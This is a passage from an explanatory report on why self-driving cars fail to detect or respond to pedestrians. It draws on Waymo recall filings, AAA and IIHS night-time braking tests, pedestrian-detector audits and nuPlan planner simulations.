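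Koopman's speculation that learned behaviour is hard to remove, mentioned in the first section, would also explain why faults return, but the evidence from Waymo is indirect. The August 2025 fault came from a change to prediction that altered behaviour around school buses, apparently unintentionally. It shows that a change in one part of a system can undo good behaviour in another. This can also happen with hand-written software, and Waymo has not said how much of the behaviour involved was learned. The return of the freeway incidents is consistent with Koopman's view, but also with an update that missed some kinds of closure.

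### What the public files leave out

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo twelve questions to gather the facts it needed to choose among such explanations (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version each vehicle was running during each incident. It requested video of every incident and the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. It also asked what part remote assistants had played and what criteria they or the software could use to decide to pass a stopped bus.

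The recall filings and news reports contain hardly any of this. Twenty violations in Austin could mean that the cars failed once in fifty encounters or once in five thousand. Outsiders cannot tell which violations in early November involved cars that already had the update, because they don't have the software versions. They also lack the planned and predicted paths, so they cannot distinguish a car that missed the flashing lights from one that detected them and drove on for another reason.

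The filings also give little detail about causes. Both the school-bus and construction-zone filings leave the field for describing the cause blank, and the explanations come from the field describing the defect. The "and/or" in the construction-zone filing makes it impossible to tell how many of the seven Bay Area cars recognised the closure before crossing it.

Incident counts also depend on who was watching, as the difference between Austin and Atlanta shows. Waymo monitors its own fleet and itself noticed the increase in October 2025, so it presumably has much better figures. NHTSA gave Waymo until 20 January 2026 to answer and allowed it to request confidential treatment for anything it considered a business secret.

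## Track tests of braking for pedestrians in the dark

Waymo's public files record failures but not successful encounters. A track test records both, because the tester decides how often a car meets the hazard. Testers can also change one condition at a time, which crash investigators cannot do. Two American organisations have driven cars at pedestrian dummies in the dark: the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They tested ordinary cars whose automatic emergency braking backs up a human driver, so the results apply only indirectly to robotaxis.

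### How a test run works

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes tests of four new saloon cars on a closed course in California. The adult dummy is 71 inches tall, moves its legs as if walking, and reflects radar and infrared light roughly as a person would. A motorised platform carries it across the lane at 3.1 mph (1.4 metres per second). Light barriers along the track detect the car, and a controller times the platform so that the dummy reaches the middle of the car's path at the moment the car would arrive if it did not brake. The driver holds a set speed to within half a mile per hour and does not touch the brake pedal.

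The car may stop short of the dummy, hit it at a reduced speed or hit it without slowing. Testers record the impact speed as well as whether the car hit the dummy, because braking too late to stop can still greatly reduce the harm.

Testers also repeat each run because results can vary even when the set-up stays the same. In daylight at 20 mph, the Honda Accord avoided the dummy in three of five runs, touched it at 0.6 mph in another, and hit it at full speed in the remaining one, with a warning 0.02 seconds before impact. A single run could have made the system look either excellent or useless. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five daylight runs, while the Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 did not avoid it in any.

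AAA then repeated the test at night, starting an hour after sunset under a bright moon. Each car approached four times at 25 mph, with its low beams on and no street lighting. No car braked or gave a warning in any of the sixteen runs.

AAA's tests differed in speed as well as lighting, with runs at 25 mph at night and at 20 and 30 mph in daylight. The Camry also failed to react in its one daylight run at 30 mph, so speed may explain part of its result at night. Darkness is the obvious explanation for the other three cars, which all gave a warning in daylight at 30 mph, although sometimes far too late, but gave none in the dark at 25 mph.

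The owner's manuals of all four cars warned that the system might not detect pedestrians at night. The manufacturers therefore knew about this case and left the driver to handle it, much as Tesla did with cross traffic in its manual.

### Six years of improvement

AAA repeated the night test at the same speed with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same four models. According to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, up from zero. The motoring site Carscoops reports that the Camry avoided every collision at night, so if each car made the same number of runs, the other three must have averaged about 47%.

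Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) describes the other 40% of runs as failures to detect the dummy, but AAA's avoidance rate measures only whether the car hit it. The 40% could therefore include runs in which the car detected the dummy but braked too late.

IIHS had found similarly wide differences among 2022 models. It tested cars on low and high beams, with one dummy crossing the road and another positioned along it. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* gives its top rating to four models: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. Cars rated "basic" sometimes avoided the dummy at the lower test speeds but never at the higher ones. The worst cars hardly slowed in several scenarios, even on high beams. The Camry's results in 2019, 2022 and 2025 suggest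 that a manufacturer can largely solve the problem at these speeds with equipment it can sell in a family car.

### Clothing that helps people and confuses cars

Pedestrians can wear something reflective to help drivers notice them at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for IIHS whether this also works on automatic braking. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, all small SUVs, at a dummy on a crosswalk. All three braking systems used cameras, and two also used radar.

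Each car approached at 40 km/h (25 mph). The dummy crossed from the near side of the road or from the far side, and the crosswalk was unlit or had an average of 10 or 20 lux of street lighting. (The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux at crosswalks.) The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing;
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket;
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints;
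- white clothing.

That makes 24 combinations on low beams. Kidd and Spivey added two on high beams, with the dummy in black and no street lighting. They ran each combination up to three times, but did fewer runs if a car consistently failed to respond or consistently slowed almost to a stop.

The strips are based on research showing that people readily recognise a walking figure from the movement of its joints, even when they can see little else. Strips at the wrists, knees and ankles therefore make a pedestrian easier for drivers to notice.

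The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The Mazda reduced its speed by 41% on average and the Honda by 22%, so ranking the two by collisions alone would wrongly make the Honda look safer for pedestrians.

The table gives the average speed reduction before impact. A figure of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

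| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, low beams, 20 lux | Slowed | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams, any lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all runs but one |
| White, low beams | Slowed only with street lighting | 34%, whatever the lighting | 100% |

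The Honda never slowed for a dummy wearing the jacket or the strips, under any street lighting. Those outfits made up 12 of its 26 test combinations, or roughly two dozen runs, which is too many for chance to explain. The Honda did slow for the same dummy in plain black on a lit crosswalk.

Brightness alone cannot explain these results. The jacket helped the Mazda on an unlit road, where it slowed by 53% instead of 30%, but at 20 lux the Mazda slowed less for the jacket than for black clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may treat bright strips on a dark background as separate pieces rather than one human shape. They cannot confirm this, because track tests don't record what the software computed. But the dummy's path and speed did not depend on its clothes, so the fault must start in perception. At least one of the two cars that failed had radar, since two of the three cars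 tested were equipped with it.

The experiment did not show whether real safety clothing causes the same problem, because road workers wear their reflective strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black. AAA tested this in 2025 with the most visible class of American workwear. During the day, the clothing did not make avoidance worse, and the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection in at least one car. The early perception system that Koopman recalls had a similar weakness with people in bright yellow.

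A person in a reflective vest on a dark road is a known case, since employers issue the vests for that situation. The Subaru's results show that a camera-based system can brake for a pedestrian in reflective clothing.

### Why the benefit vanished on unlit roads

Crash records are consistent with the track tests. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking, using models on which it was optional. One method compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The other used a type of crash that the system cannot affect to estimate how much the cars were driven.

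Suppose cars without the system have 40 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it have 30. Being hit from behind has nothing to do with pedestrian detection, so the difference suggests that the system prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes. This method is useful for studying darkness because police reports normally include the light conditions of each crash, whereas insurance records don't include how much a car is driven at night.

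IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that pedestrian crash rates were 27% lower for cars with these systems, and injury crash rates 30% lower. The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% at dawn, at dusk or on lit roads at night. It found no difference on unlit roads at night.

The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how many deaths the system prevents. In 2020, unlit roads at night accounted for about 14% of American pedestrian crashes but about 36% of the fatal ones. If the system prevents no crashes on unlit roads at night and a third of all others, it prevents about 28% of all crashes, close to the measured figure, but only about 21% of fatal ones. The 21% estimate assumes the system works as well in fatal crashes as in minor ones, which is doubtful because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

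The benefit is most likely missing because cameras do not get enough light. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, so they light a pedestrian late and from the feet up. Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier IIHS experiment in which cars braked later and slowed less at night with low beams than at night with high beams or in daylight. Radar does not need light, but darkness can still prevent braking if the brakes engage only when radar and camera agree, as in the Tesla at Delray Beach.

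Traffic also tends to be faster on unlit roads, which gives any system less time to respond. Crash records do not easily separate the effects of speed and darkness, but the track tests can because they hold speed constant. At 25 mph, which is slow for an unlit road, darkness was enough to make most of the 2019 cars fail.

Cicchino's result describes cars sold before 2022, and AAA's later tests suggest that newer ones would do better. But Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, found that the braking systems' effect on crash risk varied with the light, and that their real-world performance fell well short of what researchers had expected. In the collisions that still happened, pedestrians and cyclists suffered equally severe injuries whether or not the car had the system.

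That last finding seems odd, because a car that brakes late should at least hit people more slowly. The systems may often not have braked at all in these collisions, as in many of the track runs. Or they may have prevented the mildest collisions, in which case the remaining ones would be more severe on average, hiding any benefit from slowing. The comparison of injuries is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

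### The American standard and its deadline

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on almost all new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

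The rule gave large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, though some reports treat the new date as settled.

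NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told the trucking magazine Land Line that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". AAA's jump from 0% to 60% does not contradict this, because AAA tested at 25 mph and the standard goes up to 45 mph.

To stop in time, a car must react at least *t* + *v*/2*a* seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, which is the stopping distance from the first section divided by the car's speed. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is 1.3 seconds at 25 mph and 1.9 seconds at 45 mph. AAA's dummy covers 1.8 metres in the first case and 2.7 metres in the second. The edge of AAA's 12-foot test lane is 1.8 metres from its centre, so at 25 mph the software can react as late as when the dummy reaches the edge of the lane, but at 45 mph it has to react when the dummy is still almost a metre outside.

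A car that stops for AAA's dummy at 25 mph may be doing very little prediction. At 45 mph it has to predict that the person will keep walking, and some people do stop at the edge of a lane. It also has to detect the person from 39 metres away instead of about 14, often on low beams. A car that avoids more of the people who step out will also brake more often for people who were never going to.

Manufacturers also complain about erratic braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 and calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. The group says that without substantial changes, the rule will make cars with automatic braking unpredictable and erratic to drive, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The only requirement the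 group singles out there is that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, which does not concern pedestrians. NHTSA has invited comments on technical changes as well as on the date, so the requirements could also change.

NHTSA has also delayed a milder measure, its plan to add pedestrian braking to the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers. NHTSA (2025) moved the start from the 2026 model year to 2027.

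### What a pass leaves out

A track test can repeat a known case and give a pass or fail result each time. If the Honda CR-V repeatedly fails to slow for a pedestrian dummy wearing reflective strips, an unusual event can't explain the failures. Engineers can also rerun the test after every software change. No public test of this kind existed for Waymo's school bus cases.

A pass, however, reveals little about how a car will perform under other conditions. In AAA's other daytime tests in 2019, results varied widely across everyday situations. At 20 mph, the cars avoided a single adult crossing the road in 40% of runs, two adults alongside the road in 20%, and a child darting out from between parked cars in 11%. When the dummy crossed just after a right-hand bend, none of the cars slowed.

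Manufacturers also know the tests in advance. The dummies meet published specifications, and AAA took its dummy's walking speed from the protocol of the European car-rating programme, Euro NCAP. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy may lead to software that recognises the dummy better than it recognises people, and they recommend that testers vary its clothing. Their results fit this worry, since the Honda responded only when the dummy wore plain black or white clothes, but software trained entirely on real pedestrians could fail in the same way if too few of them wore reflective strips.

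Another weakness of runs in which the dummy always crosses is that a car that braked for every shadow would pass them all. Land Line reports complaints from truck drivers about emergency braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by a guardrail on a bend, and NHTSA has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since 2023. To measure false alarms, a tester needs runs in which the right response is to drive on, for example past a dummy that walks up to the kerb and stops.

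A robotaxi's lidar supplies its own light, so a dark road and a black coat should matter much less to it than to a camera, and the AAA and IIHS results probably overstate how often a robotaxi would fail to detect a pedestrian at these speeds. The effect of reflective clothing is less certain, because it also returns laser pulses unusually strongly, and how that affects detection depends on the sensor and software. But these tests mostly examine detection, and in Tempe the software went wrong later, in labelling Elaine Herzberg and forecasting her path. A dummy that walks straight across at a constant speed in front of a car doing 25 mph is a very easy case for both of those steps.

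## Experiments on recorded sensor data: what perception misses

Track tests record whether a car braked, but not what its software computed. Researchers can study perception on its own by running detection software on recordings from cars driven through a city. People draw a box around each pedestrian in the images, and a program compares these boxes with the detector's. One such experiment can cover nearly 200,000 pedestrians, most of them doing nothing unusual.

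These experiments used research detectors that anyone can download. Robotaxi companies do not publish their detectors, which may miss far fewer people. The experiments are therefore more useful for learning which ordinary conditions make detection harder than for estimating how often a particular car fails.

### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians, and a detector returns four boxes, each with a confidence score. In order of score, the first, second and fourth boxes each match a different pedestrian, and the third surrounds a litter bin. The detector misses the remaining pedestrian.

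- Precision is the share of boxes that are right, here 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of pedestrians the detector finds, also 3 out of 4, or 75%.
- Miss rate is the share it does not find, 25%.
- Average precision also takes account of the order. Going down the list, precision is 1/1 when the first pedestrian turns up, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The one the detector never finds counts as zero. The average over the four pedestrians is 69%.

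A box normally counts as a match if its overlap with the human's box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. A box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still match.

Precision and miss rate depend on the score a box must reach to count (the threshold). If engineers keep only the top two boxes in the example, precision rises to 100%, but the miss rate rises to 50%. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, missed 6% of pedestrians when every box counted, 20% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75. The detector had therefore drawn boxes around most of the pedestrians it missed at 0.75, but given those boxes low scores. A lower threshold would recover these pedestrians but also produce more false alarms, whose number the study does not report.

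### Darkness and rain

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of ordinary conditions in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, later revised and retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the misses they reported were among pedestrians who are easier to detect.

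The table gives the share of adults that six of the detectors missed. The first four detect only pedestrians. The last two are general detectors, which also find things like cars and traffic lights. The day and night figures come from the 2023 version, and the weather figures come from the revision.

| Detector | Day | Night | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 27% | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| CSP | 29% | 63% | 27% | 49% |
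| MGAN | 28% | 50% | 26% | 53% |
| PRNet | 35% | 73% | 33% | 53% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 7% | 11% | 5% | 4% |

All six did worse at night, but the pedestrian-only detectors worsened far more in absolute terms, with their average miss rate rising from about 29% to 63%. All the detectors worked from the same images, so darkness alone does not force a camera-based detector to miss most adults. A likely cause is the training data. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN trained on CityPersons, a dataset of daytime images. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, they tested these detectors on a known case, night, that the training data had left out.

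The rain results are harder to interpret. The four general detectors missed about 8% of adults in both dry and wet weather. That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' suggestion that droplets on the camera disrupted the detectors, since droplets would affect all of them. But on a small subset of people with skin-tone labels, the same four missed 18% of light-skinned people in rain and 5% in dry weather. The overall figures pool several datasets, so they could hide a real drop in detection if the rainy images came mostly from an easier dataset. Rain probably makes detection worse, but the size of the effect is unclear from these figures.

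Labels are also less certain in the dark. If annotators overlook a pedestrian in a shadow, the detector's failure to find her does not count as a miss, and a correct detection may count as a false alarm. True miss rates at night could therefore be higher than the published ones. Annotators also agreed less at night about the age of the people they could see. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.85 on European night images and 0.93 on the matching daytime set. They could not tell whether it was raining in 1,840 of the 5,917 images they checked.

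None of these experiments used lidar or radar, so they do not measure how many of the missed people a second sensor would detect. Lidar should detect many of those missed because of darkness, as its detection of Elaine Herzberg suggests.

### Hidden legs and side views

Parked cars, low walls and hedges hide people's legs on almost any street. To measure how this affects detection, Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors using a dataset with 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The dataset's makers had marked 17 points on each body, such as ankles, elbows and eyes, and noted which were hidden. The researchers compared miss rates for people with a given point hidden and people with it visible.

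At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. A hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, a hidden wrist, elbow or shoulder by 12, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 5. These effects can't just be added together, because an object that hides the ankles often hides the knees too. A person stepping out from behind a parked car is a known case, but these detectors have the most trouble finding her just before she comes into full view, when early detection would be most useful.

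Posture and viewing angle affected detection even among people who appeared fairly large in the image. At the same threshold, the detectors' miss rate was 7 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs straight and close together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the camera, and 6 points higher than for people seen from behind. People waiting at a kerb typically stand with their legs straight and together, and a car sees people crossing the road from the side. These differences are modest compared with the effect of hidden legs, but they affect the people a car most needs to detect.

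The study has no category for people pushing bicycles. The nearest is people with a bent elbow, who might be holding a phone or pushing a cart. The detectors' miss rate for them was 5 percentage points lower than for people with straight arms, which suggests that people pushing something are not especially hard to detect. It does not show that the software would keep giving such a person the same label, as it failed to do for the woman in Tempe. Neither study sorted people by clothing, so the track tests with reflective strips remain the better evidence on clothing.

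The researchers also retrained the small YOLOv12 model on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.25, the penalty for a hidden ankle fell from 33 points to 21, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 4 points to 8, and the overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%. The additional training on pedestrians helped with one known case but made another worse, which a developer who tested only for hidden ankles would have missed.

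### Children and skin tone

Both audits of age found that detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age labels to an older set of photographs and used it to test the 24 top-ranked methods from a leading benchmark. All 24 had higher miss rates for children. Most were older techniques, but Li and colleagues found the same with eight newer detectors, which on average missed 47% of children and 27% of adults. The gap was significant for all eight.

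A later revision changed some of the figures, but the gap between adults and children remained about as large. In the revision, Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 27% of children. Children made up only 3% of the people with age labels, so the detector's overall miss rate would be below 6%, which would hide how often it missed children.

To check whether the small number of children explained the gap, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to four-fifths of the adults from the test. The gap stayed the same, but that was almost guaranteed, because a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as all of them. The gap also appears across detectors and datasets, which is stronger evidence that it is real. With 591 children, chance could move a miss rate of 27% by a few percentage points, but not by twenty. The estimates for night are much weaker because those images contained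 only about 70 children, of whom the four pedestrian-only detectors missed about 80%.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to size, since both children and undetected people tended to have small boxes. A person's height in an image is inversely proportional to their distance from the camera. At 39 metres, the stopping distance given in the first section for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a child 1.1 metres tall looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 64 metres. If size is the whole explanation, the detectors should miss adults at the greater distance as often as children at the shorter one. The published comparison does not match children with adults of the same height in the image, so it cannot show whether children's proportions or movements add to the problem. Either way, a child is harder to detect than an adult at the distance where the car has to brake.

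The evidence on skin tone has weakened. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided pedestrians in an American driving dataset into lighter and darker skin tones and found that detectors performed worse on the darker group. Neither time of day nor whether people were partly hidden explained the difference. The 2023 version of the paper by Li and colleagues, which drew on the same dataset, seemed to confirm the finding, with detectors missing dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often on average.

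Almost all of that average came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points. The average gap for the other six was 0.2 points. In the revised version, the two large gaps are gone. In dry weather, YOLOX missed 4.2% of light-skinned people and 3.5% of dark-skinned people, and the eight detectors on average missed 25.5% of light-skinned people and 25.9% of dark-skinned people. Two of the eight still had a significant gap. The later work no longer gives much support to the general claim that detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, so the paper's original title, which makes that claim, is out of date. This does not refute the 2019 finding, because the two studies tested different detectors.

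### Why 95% of frames may not be enough

All the figures so far are counts of people in single images, but a car has to follow the same person from one image to the next. Two detectors with the same single-image score can differ greatly in how well they let a car do this.

Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames per second and finds a woman in 95% of them, but its label for her changes every four frames on average, perhaps from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" and back. To hold one label for a full second, it must find her in ten frames in a row and keep the same label across the nine steps between them. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of this is

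0.95¹⁰ × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.60 × 0.075 ≈ 0.045.

The detector therefore keeps the same label for a full second less than 5% of the time. A tracker that can bridge a missing frame raises this only to about 7.5%. If the label changed once in a hundred frames, the figure would be about 55% without bridging. A score that measures only whether the detector found someone would be 95% at either rate of label change. A score that also required the right label would penalise the changes, but would still not distinguish one long lapse from many short ones.

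Real errors are not independent, because successive frames look much alike. Long runs of correct detections are therefore more likely than in the example, and so are long runs of misses. At the extreme, a detector that finds nineteen people in every frame and never finds the twentieth also scores 95%. Readers cannot tell from the score that the detector misses the same person every time, or that a parked car hides her legs.

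Label changes do the most harm in software that, like Uber's in Tempe, discards an object's history each time.

Replaying a recording cannot show whether the car would have braked in time, because the recorded car follows its original path whatever the software under test decides. When Uber replayed the Tempe data through its newer software, the first brake command was informative, but the images after it no longer matched what a braking car would have recorded. Not every miss is dangerous either, since a detector may miss someone at 80 metres but find her reliably from 60, which leaves enough room to stop at city speeds.

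### Two models that disagree

Scoring a detector requires human labels, which are expensive. In his dissertation *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2025), Bogdoll points out that developers usually reserve 70% to 85% of their labelled data for training. This leaves a small test set, although their vehicles record far more driving that nobody labels. He looked for failures in unlabelled recordings by giving two models the same task and checking where they disagreed.

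The task was to decide whether each lidar point belonged to a moving or stationary object. The first model learned from human labels. It combined the object's type with an estimate of whether it was moving, so it could distinguish a cyclist waiting at a red light from one riding past.

The second model learned from unlabelled scans by predicting where each point would be in the next scan. The software subtracted the car's own movement, grouped the points, and counted a group as moving if its median speed was above 1.1 metres per second. Where the two models gave different answers, a person checked the camera image to see which was wrong.

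Bogdoll applied this to 20,350 frames recorded in and around Karlsruhe and not selected for unusual objects. The first model labelled walking pedestrians and a moving cyclist as stationary and a parked car as moving. It had repeated trouble at red lights. The second model also made mistakes, especially when the car turned or crossed a speed bump. In these cases the lidar had registered the objects, but the software misinterpreted the data.

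The two models agreed on about 95% of points, but nearly all of these were points that both classified as stationary, such as walls and parked cars. They agreed that a point was moving in only 0.9% of cases and disagreed in 4.6%, so they disagreed on more than four-fifths of the points that at least one model classified as moving. These are points rather than objects, so one misclassified building can contribute a great many. Even so, the overall figure is a poor measure of how well the models agree on moving things.

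According to the dissertation's summary, the method revealed failures "most often in seemingly normal situations". This finding is based on inspection by hand, with no published count of failures by type. It also partly reflects the data, because a search through ordinary driving will mostly find failures in ordinary driving. When Bogdoll ran the models on scenes that other researchers had chosen for their unusual objects, the disagreement rose to between 26% and 30% of points. Some of that increase may come from unfamiliar sensors and places, but the disagreement was 27% even on scenes from the original Karlsruhe recordings.

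Ordinary scenes can still produce most of the failures because there are so many of them. Disagreement is about 5% in ordinary scenes and 27% in unusual ones, so ordinary scenes account for most of the disagreement as long as fewer than about one scene in seven contains an unusual object. That is very likely true of normal driving, although disagreement is only a rough stand-in for failure.

The method can also miss errors. It covered only points within 25 metres of the car, well short of the 39-metre stopping distance. The second model treats anyone walking slower than 1.1 metres per second as stationary, so the method misses the error if the first model does the same. Bogdoll found a few cases where both models were wrong, including two walking pedestrians whom both labelled stationary.

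### What a search for unusual scenes leaves out

Researchers compare two models to find contradictions in their output, whereas most searches for edge cases look for unusual input. Rahmani and colleagues say that searches through existing data aim to find "unusual or infrequent patterns". Some of these methods run in the car while it drives and save only unusual scenes, which avoids storing large amounts of common driving data.

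Bogdoll tested such a method in another part of his dissertation. He trained a model to reconstruct ordinary scenes, using camera and lidar data from simulated driving without unusual objects. When a scene contained something the model had not learned, such as an animal standing in the road, the reconstruction differed from the original image, and the software marked the difference as unusual. The method did much better than an earlier one that also needed no labels, but it was far from precise. With the better of two programs for outlining objects, a setting that caught 95% of the unusual pixels would also have flagged 42% of the ordinary ones.

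Making the novelty detector more precise would not help it find perception failures in ordinary scenes. If the training data include many walking pedestrians, the model reconstructs another one well and gives her a low novelty score. The score does not depend on whether the car's perception system labels her correctly. A filter in the car that used this score would discard the recording even if perception had failed, and the developer would lose evidence of a fault that could recur on any street.

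An unusual event can also look ordinary if the filter examines too little of the scene. In *Space, Time, and Interaction*, Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. It follows the same path as a car with a green light, so a filter that examines only paths will miss it. Such a filter would also miss a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus, because its path resembles that of a car passing a parked vehicle.

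Novelty filters can help with known cases. They measure how rare a situation is in the training data, not on the road, so they can flag a common situation that the developer forgot to collect data on. For instance, a filter trained only on daytime images should flag a pedestrian at night.

Bogdoll's results suggest that the two kinds of search find largely different things. When he used disagreement to locate the labelled unusual objects, only 13% of the disputed points belonged to one, and disagreement picked out only 26% of those objects' points. The second figure is low partly because the models did not examine every point. He also describes how Kaljavesi and colleagues later extended the idea beyond perception. On a test track, they compared a system built in stages with an end-to-end model and looked for places where the two planned different paths or speeds. The comparison covered situations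 such as overtaking and pedestrians partly hidden from view, and it exposed problems in both systems.

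## Simulation experiments: how prediction and planning fail at ordinary crossings

Researchers can study prediction and planning separately from perception by using a simulator that gives the planner the true position of every road user. They can run the same crossing as often as they like. Other simulators also generate camera images and lidar points, so researchers can test the whole system at once.

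### Two ways to score a plan

Suppose a human driver in a recording is travelling at 10 metres per second when a woman steps into the lane 22 metres ahead and stands still. The driver brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops after 20 metres. Plan A brakes at 2 metres per second squared and hits her at about 3.5 metres per second. Plan B brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops after 10 metres.

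The easiest way to score these plans is to compare them with the recorded drive. A program measures the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position every half-second and averages the results. Over four seconds, the average is 1.6 metres for plan A and 5.6 metres for plan B, so plan A gets the better score even though it hits the woman.

In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what happens next. The simulator carries out the first part of the plan, updates the scene and gets a new plan, repeating this until the drive ends. It then scores the drive on measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. Small errors can build up during the drive. If a planner steers slightly too far left each time, the car eventually leaves the road. This doesn't happen when plans are compared with a recording of a human driver, because the car is put back on the driver's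 path before every new plan.

### Ordinary traffic, then jaywalkers

The nuPlan simulator, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, can score planners both ways. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare learned planners with simple rule-based ones on 1,118 scenarios of common types. Every planner received a detailed map and the true positions of other road users.

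One of the rule-based planners, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of the lane and sets its acceleration by the formula

d*v*/d*t* = *a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²),

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* the safety margin, *a* the maximum acceleration and δ a constant. The car stops accelerating as it reaches its target speed, and it brakes when the gap gets too small.

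Dauner and colleagues built a stronger planner, PDM-Closed, on this rule. It tries the rule at five target speeds and three sideways positions, which gives 15 candidate paths. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction, simulates each candidate and picks the best. If even the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

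A year later, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, a harder test that adds vehicles, obstacles and pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types, such as construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers. The jaywalkers step out as the car approaches, in places where a driver could expect them, such as bus stops, and the car always has time to react. The researchers call such situations rare, but a person crossing at a bus stop is a known case of which the recordings contain few dangerous examples.

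The table gives scores out of 100. The closed-loop scores for ordinary traffic come from simulations in which other vehicles react to the car.

| Planner | Method | Recorded drive | Closed loop, ordinary traffic | Closed loop, jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, from the route and the car's own motion only | 86 | 54 | 56 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 | 0 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 0 |
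| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 66 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 | 48 |

PDM-Open had the best recorded-drive score without any information about other road users, so a high recorded-drive score is no evidence that a planner responds to pedestrians. The two rule-based planners had the worst recorded-drive scores but the best closed-loop scores in ordinary traffic.

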